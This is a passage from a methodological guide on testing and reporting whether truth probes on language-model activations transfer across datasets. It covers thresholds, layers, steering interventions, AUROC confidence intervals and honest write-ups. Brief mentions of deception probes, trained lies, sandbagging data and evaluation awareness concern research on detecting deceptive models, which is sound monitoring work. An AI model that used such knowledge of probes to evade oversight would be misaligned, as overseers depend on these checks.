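| No signal | Every probe scores near 0.5 | The model doesn't encode the answer there, or the test is too weak | Add training data and decode something known to be present |

### Labels and missing knowledge

Suppose that half of the statements are true and that a share e of each class has the wrong label. If the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores, a probe with a real AUROC of A will appear to have

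$$A_{\text{observed}} = A(1-2e) + e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.98 falls to 0.88. Rechecking a random sample of the labels avoids the bias that comes from rechecking only the statements the probe got wrong, where corrections can only help the probe.

To check for missing knowledge, the tester can ask the model for each fact in ordinary wording. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Probes far outperformed P(True) on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, but only matched it on ordinary questions. So it is worth asking in more than one way before counting a fact as unknown.

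### A moved threshold

Suppose a probe's scores have a mean of +1.5 for true statements and −1.5 for false ones, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how three changes affect the probe.

| Change on the target set | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.98 |
| Every score falls by 1.5 | 75% | 0.98 |
| The standard deviation doubles | 77% | 0.86 |
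| Scores fall by 3, but only for half of the subjects | 73% | 0.87 |

When every score falls by 1.5, the true statements centre on 0 and the false ones on −3. The probe then misclassifies half of the true statements and almost none of the false ones, so its average accuracy is 75%. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so AUROC stays at 0.98, and moving the cut-off to −1.5 brings accuracy back to 93%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers accuracy by almost as much, but moving the cut-off can't recover the loss.

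In the bottom row, the probe still has an AUROC of 0.98 within each subject, but the pooled AUROC falls because true statements about the shifted subjects score no higher than false statements about the others. The tester should therefore calculate AUROC for each subject before concluding that the signal has weakened.

If half of the target statements are true, the median score is a reasonable new cut-off and needs no labels. Otherwise the tester has to choose the cut-off using labelled statements outside the test set. A shifted cut-off may be only part of the problem. When the Apollo probe failed on trained lies, for example, its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, had fallen too.

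### Sign, layer and token

With 100 true and 100 false statements, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.04. A score of 0.46 could therefore be chance, but 0.15 is an inversion. Averaging can also hide an inversion. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on affirmative statements and 0.05 on negated ones may score about 0.5 on the mixture, which looks like no signal. If the tester reverses the sign after looking at the target labels, the result no longer counts as a transferred score.

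The best layer for a probe depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues measured how far apart true and false statements were at each layer, relative to the spread within each class, and found that this separation peaked at different layers for different tasks. To find out whether a poor layer explains a failed transfer, the tester can train a new probe on the source data at the layer that works best for the target. This didn't help Kumar's deception probes, whose average transfer score fell from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27-billion one. He also applied the old weights to the new layer, and the scores were even lower (0.622 and 0.441). That comparison is less useful, because there is no reason to expect weights fitted to one layer to work at another.

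### Several dimensions, or no signal

Cho and colleagues report that information about correctness occupies two to eight dimensions. They used partial least squares, which picks directions one at a time by how closely the activations along them vary with the labels. In GPT-2, AUROC peaked at 0.76 with three dimensions and fell to 0.62 with 32, probably because the extra dimensions added mostly noise.

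This is consistent with the one-direction claim, because a linear probe on eight dimensions still uses a single direction in the full space. The first direction that partial least squares finds is essentially the difference between the class averages, and the later ones largely correct it for noise. In Cho and colleagues' data, the difference between the averages alone reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91, and the full method added only 0.03 to 0.08. More flexible classifiers did no better than a linear probe. A real failure of the linear form looks more like Sun and colleagues' result for digits, where a probe that placed the digits along a line failed but probes that arranged them in a circle succeeded.

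If every probe scores near 0.5, the test itself may be too weak, possibly because the probes had too few training examples. On GPT-2, the AUROC of a simple classifier based on the two class averages rose from 0.60 with 5 labelled examples to 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. The tester should also use the same code to decode something that the activations almost certainly contain, such as the subject of the statement. If that fails too, the fault is probably in the code or the choice of token.

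### The dispute over failed transfer

Researchers disagree about what it means when a source probe fails on the target set even though the labels, knowledge, threshold and layer are all in order. Haller and colleagues think the model's knowledge is brittle. Kumar blames narrow training data for the probe's failure on new styles. Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction exists but that probes trained on one dataset miss it. The model might also have separate directions for different kinds of statement, as Azizian and colleagues conclude.

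These explanations lead to different predictions only if we distinguish joint training that includes the target domain from joint training that leaves it out.

| Explanation | Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Joint probe, target included | Joint probe, target left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle knowledge | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Narrow training data | Low | High | High | High, if the data vary in the right way |
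| General direction not found | Low | High | High | High, if the data cover enough domains |
| Separate directions | Low | High | High | Low |

Of the possible explanations, only brittle knowledge would lead us to expect a low score from the retrained probe. The drops that Haller and colleagues found with typos and unusual word order fit this explanation, although the model may simply have parsed the damaged sentences incorrectly. Their negation results don't fit it, because negating the statements did not lower the AUROC of retrained non-linear probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probe and not from the model's representations. The negation results are still ambiguous, since a probe retrained only on negated statements can succeed without using the "not".

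A failure can also have two causes at once. When Poulis and colleagues moved from counting two cities to counting five, truth became harder to decode, and the direction found with two cities was also wrong for five.

The signal may have weakened because the probe's training data were too narrow in style, because the probe missed a general direction, or both. Either problem would produce the same pattern, but the remedies differ. More varied wording on the same subject should be enough to fix the first, while the second should also require statements from other domains. Kumar's probes improved on unseen styles after training on other styles, which supports the first remedy, although most of the recovery seems to have come from changing the layer.

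The evidence for a general direction comes mainly from joint training. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one question-answering dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39–0.66 on others. Joint training on several datasets raised the AUROCs to 0.73–0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters. Ying and colleagues found a similar recovery across kinds of truth and lying. But if the joint training includes the kind of data used for testing, a probe could succeed by combining separate directions, even if there is no general one.

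*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) takes another approach to the poor transfer from truth to sycophancy in chat models. The AUROC of transferred probes reached 0.83 when a Gemma model's activations were restricted to a smaller subspace shared by lying and sycophancy. The paper concludes that probes on the full activations also pick up features that the two tasks don't share. This is good evidence that the tasks overlap, though the paper describes its directions for lying and sycophancy as aligned but not identical. Finding the shared subspace requires data from both tasks, so the method doesn't show that a probe could have succeeded without data from the target task.

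Joint training without the target is the most informative test, but results are mixed. Azizian and colleagues found a large loss, which favours separate directions, while Liu and colleagues got roughly 70% accuracy on new tasks, which favours a signal that is at least partly general. Neither study tested whether one direction at one layer marks true statements of every kind.

### How a retrained probe can mislead

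A high score for a retrained probe doesn't prove that the model still encodes truth on the target set, because the probe may have learned to do part of the task itself. For example, it may classify "and" statements by counting their true parts, even if the model has never combined those parts.

Sun and colleagues' addition probes probably didn't compute the sums themselves, since they succeeded only in layers much deeper than the one where both numbers could already be decoded. But this isn't conclusive, because a later layer may hold the same two numbers in a form that is easier for a probe to add.

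Retraining can also teach the probe a confounder that exists only in the target set. Garg re-examined published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probe scores whether the model had inferred anything about the user. When Garg trained the text classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues were specific to the dataset.

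A probe retrained on the target set could learn a cue other than truth if, for example, one model wrote all the false target statements. To check for this, the tester can run a text-only classifier and also apply the retrained probe to the source set. A high score on the source set would be hard to explain by a cue that exists only in the target set. A low score is less informative, since the model might represent truth along a different direction in each set.

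### Running an intervention

An intervention changes the activations along a direction and measures what happens to the model's output. It tests the use claim, so it can't replace the checks above. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose the layer, the tokens and the direction in advance, and scale the direction d to length 1.
2. Shift the activation h along d, or remove its variation along d.
3. Measure the effect on answers that the tester didn't use to find the direction, such as the change in log probability between the true answer and a false one.
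4. Measure the side effects on unrelated text.
5. Repeat the experiment with the opposite sign and with several random directions.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shifts activations with

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\, d$$

where a is the strength and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. To remove a direction, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model chooses its output language, uses the same formula as Ying and colleagues but measures h from the average activation μ:

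$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If the average activation is μ = (1, 2), replacing the value of h = (3, 4) along d = (1, 0) with the average gives (1, 4). Doing this to every activation gives them all the same value along d, so the model can no longer use differences in that direction. Setting the value to 0 instead could produce activations that the model never normally has.

A strong enough shift in any direction will change some answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore compares directions at the same side effect, measured on 200 neutral sentences:

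$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{v} p_0(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p_T(v\mid x)}$$

Here p₀ and p_T are the probabilities of the next token v after sentence x, without and with the intervention, and N is the number of sentences. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the intervention changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, K is about 0.02. The paper points out that equal values of K on neutral text don't guarantee equal disruption on the test questions.

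The paper's own results show why comparing against random directions matters. It reports the effects of pushing three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters towards "unknown", a direction based on whether they could answer a question. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the change was specific to the "unknown" direction. Among wrong answers to questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, the push towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the random direction for comparison, the 11% might have looked like recovered knowledge.

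Another useful control is to push both ways along the direction. If it encodes correctness, pushing one way should help and pushing the other way should hurt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing either way along a correctness direction had similar effects, which depended on the size of the push. The few answers that changed were mostly to the same handful of borderline questions.

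### Why interventions are limited evidence

A successful intervention may work through something other than truth. For example, the direction might make the word "TRUE" more likely without changing how the model represents the statement, or it might encode how likely the text is, as in one of Marks and Tegmark's controls. Ying and colleagues found that their effective directions lowered the probability of wrong answers but didn't change the probability of right ones. The effects were largest where the model was already confident, so such a direction might only increase existing confidence.

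Cho and colleagues found that erasing their correctness subspace reduced detection to chance, and they conclude that the subspace is necessary. But the erasure is designed to stop probes from detecting correctness, so this result shows only that the erasure worked. To show that the model needs the subspace, they would have to measure how the model's answers change after the erasure. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses the subspace, since it shifted the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

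A failed intervention is also weak evidence, because the best direction for detecting truth may be a poor one for changing answers. Suppose the average activation for true statements differs from the average for false ones by (2, 1), and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of (0.5, 4). This probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a probe along (2, 1). But it relies mostly on the second coordinate, which is less noisy. Shifting an activation along the probe's direction therefore moves it only 55% as far from "false" towards "true" as an equally long shift along (2, 1).

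*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found the same pattern in real models. The best probes for truthfulness had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but steering with them changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the averages did. A tester who steers only with a logistic probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of truth.

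Using the difference between the averages doesn't always solve the problem. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), that direction perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones (AUROC 1.000). But when the researchers used it to try to make the model refuse questions about invented things, the model refused less often and made up more answers. A direction they picked by hand reduced the share of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

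A model may also encode the same information in several places. If its answers stay the same after the tester removes one direction, the model may be using another. The tester can keep removing directions until retrained probes fail, but each removal risks damaging unrelated abilities, so the tester needs to measure side effects at every step.

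## Reporting a weakened signal

Suppose a probe does well on one target set, inverts on another and scores 0.57 on a third. Readers need all three results, and the rules that produced them, to judge what this means for the original claim. A write-up that gives only the success or only the average will mislead them, even if every number in it is correct.

### What to include

| Item | What to write |
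|---|---|
| Claim | The wording from before the test, even if the claim has since failed |
| Target sets | Every set tested, with its number of true statements, false statements, templates and topics |
| Scores | The AUROCs of the transferred and retrained probes on each set, with intervals |
| Baselines | The raw scores of the text-only classifier, the shuffled-label probes and P(True) |
| Layer, token and threshold | The rule that picked each one, and the data it used |
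| Exclusions | How many statements, sets or models the tester dropped, and why |
| Changes of plan | What changed, why, and whether the tester had already seen results |
| Missing tests | Every planned test that the tester didn't run, and why |

Some of the papers discussed earlier handle the last rows well. Ghosh and colleagues report that two of their five hypotheses were falsified, one was partly supported, one was not supported and one was untestable. They also label their later analysis, which used more depths, as a follow-up. This label matters because the later result looks much more convincing. A permutation test of whether probes become informative earlier for factual recall than for reasoning gave p = 0.052 in the planned analysis and p = 0.004 in the follow-up. Kumar reports that he planned a fourth dataset, on deliberate underperformance, but left it out because the models rarely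 followed the instructions.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), a paper on the confidence that models state, has a useful format for reporting changes of plan. It lists each old rule next to the new rule and the reason for the change. For example, the old rule was to give default scores to questions that the model declined to answer, and the new rule is to exclude these questions and report how many there were.

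Reports should give a baseline's raw score, because the difference alone can mislead. Kumar reports that his probe on the 27-billion-parameter model beat a text-only classifier by 0.522, which is more than the 0.5 between chance and a perfect score. He notes that the text classifier had scored below chance, which inflated the difference.

A poorly trained baseline can also make a probe look informative. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of probe that predict whether an image classifier is right. One used only the classifier's confidence, and the other also used internal measurements. The researchers generated the labels from the confidence alone, so the measurements contained no additional information about them. Small neural networks still seemed to benefit from the measurements in 308 of 600 comparisons. This happened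 because the researchers kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, which often left the baseline badly fitted. In a check on 120 comparisons, choosing the version by log loss instead reduced the false gains from 50 to 0. The write-up should say how the tester trained both the baseline and the probe.

### One row for each set, and no flipped signs

Each set needs its own row because an average can hide an inversion. Kumar trained a probe on deceptive role-play using a 27-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.774 on instructed lies and 0.222 on answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs, for an average of 0.498, which is about chance. Because Kumar prints the full matrix, readers can see that the probe partly transferred to the first set and mostly inverted on the second.

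Reversing the sign of an inverted probe turns a score of 0.05 into 0.95. If testers do this whenever a score is below 0.5, no probe can score below chance. With 100 true and 100 false statements, a probe with no information would then average about 0.53, and more if the testers also picked the best layer.

Noël shows how large this effect can be. The evaluation-awareness studies he re-examined report the largest distance from 0.5 across all layers, regardless of sign. He repeated one study's procedure with randomly swapped labels, so the resulting directions could carry no information about evaluation. These directions' average scores were still 70% to 116% of the published ones, depending on the model and the prompt format.

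Flipping the probe's sign doesn't support the claim either. If a probe works on affirmative statements but inverts on negated ones, flipping it just moves the errors to the affirmative statements. The tester may report the flipped score as exploratory, next to the original, and then test the flipped probe on new statements, but the original score is what counts for the claim.

### A confidence interval for one AUROC

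Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that needs only the AUROC, A, and the numbers of true and false statements, n_T and n_F:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_T-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_F-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_T\,n_F}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random true statements both score higher than a random false one, and Q₂ the chance that one true statement scores higher than two false ones. For an AUROC of 0.57 with 300 true and 300 false statements, A² is 0.325, Q₁ is 0.399 and Q₂ is 0.414. The numerator is 0.245 + 299 × 0.0737 + 299 × 0.0890 = 48.9, and dividing by 90,000 gives 0.000543. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.023. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.57, from about 0.52 to 0.62.

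This probe is therefore probably better than chance, but only slightly. With 50 statements of each kind, the standard error would be 0.057 and the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.68, so the same score would not establish that the probe is better than chance.

The formula works poorly when the AUROC is near 1. With 50 true and 50 false statements, an AUROC of 0.99 gives an interval from 0.97 to 1.01, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. An observed AUROC of exactly 1 gives a standard error of 0, even though the probe might make a mistake on another sample. Resampling the statements doesn't help here, because every resample of a perfectly ranked set is also perfectly ranked. One solution is to match each true statement with a different false one and treat the 50 pairs as independent trials. If the probe ranks all 50 correctly, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.94.

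### Statements that share a template

The formula also assumes that the statements are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Statements from the same template, like lesions from the same patient, are not independent. If a probe misreads "The headquarters of X lie in Y", it will probably misread it for every company.

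Suppose 15 templates supply 20 true and 20 false statements each. In the extreme case, the probe gives all true statements from a template one score and all false ones another. The 600 statements then provide only as much information as 15 true and 15 false ones. If those 30 scores are independent, the standard error for an AUROC of 0.57 is about 0.11, compared with 0.023 for 600 independent scores.

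Real data usually lie between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

For AUROC, the simplest adjustment is a cluster bootstrap:

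1. List the templates. If there are 30, draw 30 at random, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the statements from each template drawn, and include them twice if the template came up twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC of this new set.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, tested this method on simulated data from a blood test for pigs, with six samples from each of 100 animals. When samples from the same animal had a correlation of 0.45, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 74% to 82% of the time. When the correlation was 0.98, they contained it only 55% to 65% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true AUROC about 94% of the time in all cases.

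Statements can also share a topic, in which case the tester can resample topics in a separate analysis and report both intervals. *SameFact* (2026), which tests how language models respond to the same safety facts in different settings, resamples matched pairs of items for its main intervals. In additional analyses, it resamples 43 families of templates or leaves out one family at a time. If a set has only four or five templates, resampling them is unreliable, and listing the AUROC for each is better.

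All these intervals treat the probe as fixed. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) states that its intervals omit variation from refitting the probes and choosing the layer, among other things. The tester can estimate the variation from refitting by retraining the probe on several random samples of the source data. Noël's results with 36 pairs of prompts suggest that the choice of prompt may matter more than refitting or the choice of layer. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a standard paper checklist, and one item on it is to state what variation the error bars cover.

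### The difference between two probes

The transferred and retrained probes face the same test statements, so their scores tend to rise and fall together from one sample to the next. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves derived from the same cases* (1983) takes this into account. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of the difference is

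$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

Suppose the transferred probe scores 0.57 and the retrained probe 0.63 on the same 300 true and 300 false statements. Their separate intervals are 0.52 to 0.62 and 0.59 to 0.67. If we ignore the correlation between the two scores, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.032 and an interval from about 0 to 0.12. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.021 and the interval is 0.02 to 0.10. This interval excludes zero, so the retrained probe is better even though the separate intervals overlap.

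The cluster bootstrap does not require an estimate of r. The tester calculates both AUROCs on each resampled set and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

A small study can easily miss a real difference. Hanley and McNeil calculate that to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, each probe needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases. This assumes separate cases for each probe and a one-sided test at the 5% level. Testing both probes on the same statements usually requires fewer cases.

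### Measures for a probe in use

Anyone who uses a probe to flag false statements needs a threshold, and needs to know the probe's recall and false-alarm rate as well as its AUROC. Recall is the share of false statements that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that it flags.

Two probes can have the same AUROC but very different recall. Suppose probe A gives half of the false statements a higher falsehood score than any true statement and can't distinguish the other half from true statements. Probe B gives half of the true statements a lower falsehood score than any false statement and can't distinguish the other half from false statements. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, probe A catches about half of the false statements, while probe B catches 2%.

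AUROC also doesn't depend on how common false statements are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are false, and a probe has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 12 false statements and 98 true ones, so only 11% of its alarms are correct. With equal numbers of true and false statements, 86% of its alarms would be correct.

If the threshold comes from the test set, the write-up should not claim independent validation. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy*, a medical study, makes no such claim because it derived its thresholds from the same patients it tested.

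If people will read the scores as probabilities, the write-up should also include calibration. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. Calibration alone doesn't show that a probe can separate true statements from false ones, because a probe that gives every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set and has an AUROC of 0.5.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in confidence scores for 842 questions. They compared the confidence that models stated with a score based on how often sampled answers agreed. Stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.037 compared with 0.070. But it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, and it separated right from wrong answers only about half as well as the agreement score.

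Accuracy is a poor way to compare probes that abstain at different rates. A probe that is 95% accurate on the 40% of statements it classifies isn't necessarily better than one that is 90% accurate on 80% of them. To compare them, the tester can score both on the same percentage of statements, using each probe's most confident classifications.

### Rewriting a claim to fit the results

The results below are invented. The tester trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities and predicted an AUROC of at least 0.80 on every target set. Each set has 300 true and 300 false statements from 30 templates, and the 95% intervals come from resampling templates.

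| Target set | Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Text-only classifier | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Negated city statements | 0.05 (0.02–0.09) | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Authors of novels | 0.57 (0.47–0.67) | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Counts of cities | 0.55 (0.45–0.65) | 0.58 (0.48–0.68) | 0.53 | 0.56 |
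| Disputed statements | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

For the negated statements, the probe was retrained on affirmative and negated statements together, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting whether the city and country match.

The draft's claim, "The model represents truth," is too vague for any result in the table to refute. The first rewrite makes it testable: "At layer 14, one direction separates true from false statements." The direction the tester found fails this test because, among negated statements, it ranks the false ones above the true ones.

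The second rewrite leaves out negation: "At layer 14, one direction separates true from false affirmative statements." This claim fails on statements about novels. The transferred probe's whole interval is below 0.80 there, even though the model can identify who wrote them and a retrained probe can decode the answer.

The third rewrite is limited to what the rows support: "At layer 14, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities also separates true from false statements about company headquarters. It ranks false negated city statements above true ones and misses its target on novels, although retrained probes succeed on both. The result for counting is inconclusive."

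This version doesn't mention a truth direction. A probe that detects whether a place belongs with the other name in the sentence would produce the same scores on company headquarters and negated statements.

The tester also chose the limits of this narrower claim after seeing the results. The claim describes these data accurately, but it needs a new test on other statements, for instance on the locations of universities. The write-up should still state the original prediction and say that it failed, because presenting the narrower claim as the original would make a failed test look like a success.

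### Wording for three kinds of result

A narrower claim names the cases that passed and says when the tester drew the line:

> The probe was expected to transfer to all four sets tested. It transferred only to the one about company headquarters (AUROC 0.95, 95% interval 0.92 to 0.97). The claim now covers only affirmative statements about locations. This limit was chosen after the results were known and has not been tested on new data.

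For a refuted prediction, the write-up gives the predicted value, the result and what remains possible:

> The probe's AUROC on novels was 0.57 (0.47 to 0.67), below the predicted minimum of 0.80. The interval includes 0.5, so it is unclear whether the probe does better than chance. A retrained probe scored 0.91, so the model's activations still contain information about which statements are true.

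An inconclusive result needs a reason, and should not read like evidence of absence:

On counting, neither probe was clearly better than chance (0.55 and 0.58). The model's own answers were also close to chance (0.56), so it may be unable to count the cities. This test does not show whether the model represents the truth of counting statements it can judge.

Other papers have useful terms for inconclusive results. Noël uses "not identified" for a published claim that the best layer shifts with model size, because resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across a quarter of the network. *Screen Before You Interpret* has a separate verdict, "Uncertifiable", for models with too little data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found a difference between two methods of making a model deceptive, but the difference did not reappear in other models. The paper reports this as a failure to reproduce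 the difference, not as proof that the two methods are equivalent.

Before reporting "no signal", the tester should check that the test could have found one. Liang and colleagues removed the false gains from their comparison, then planted a weak but real signal in the data. The corrected comparison missed it in all 20 attempts in each of two settings, so its negative results are weak evidence against signals of that size.
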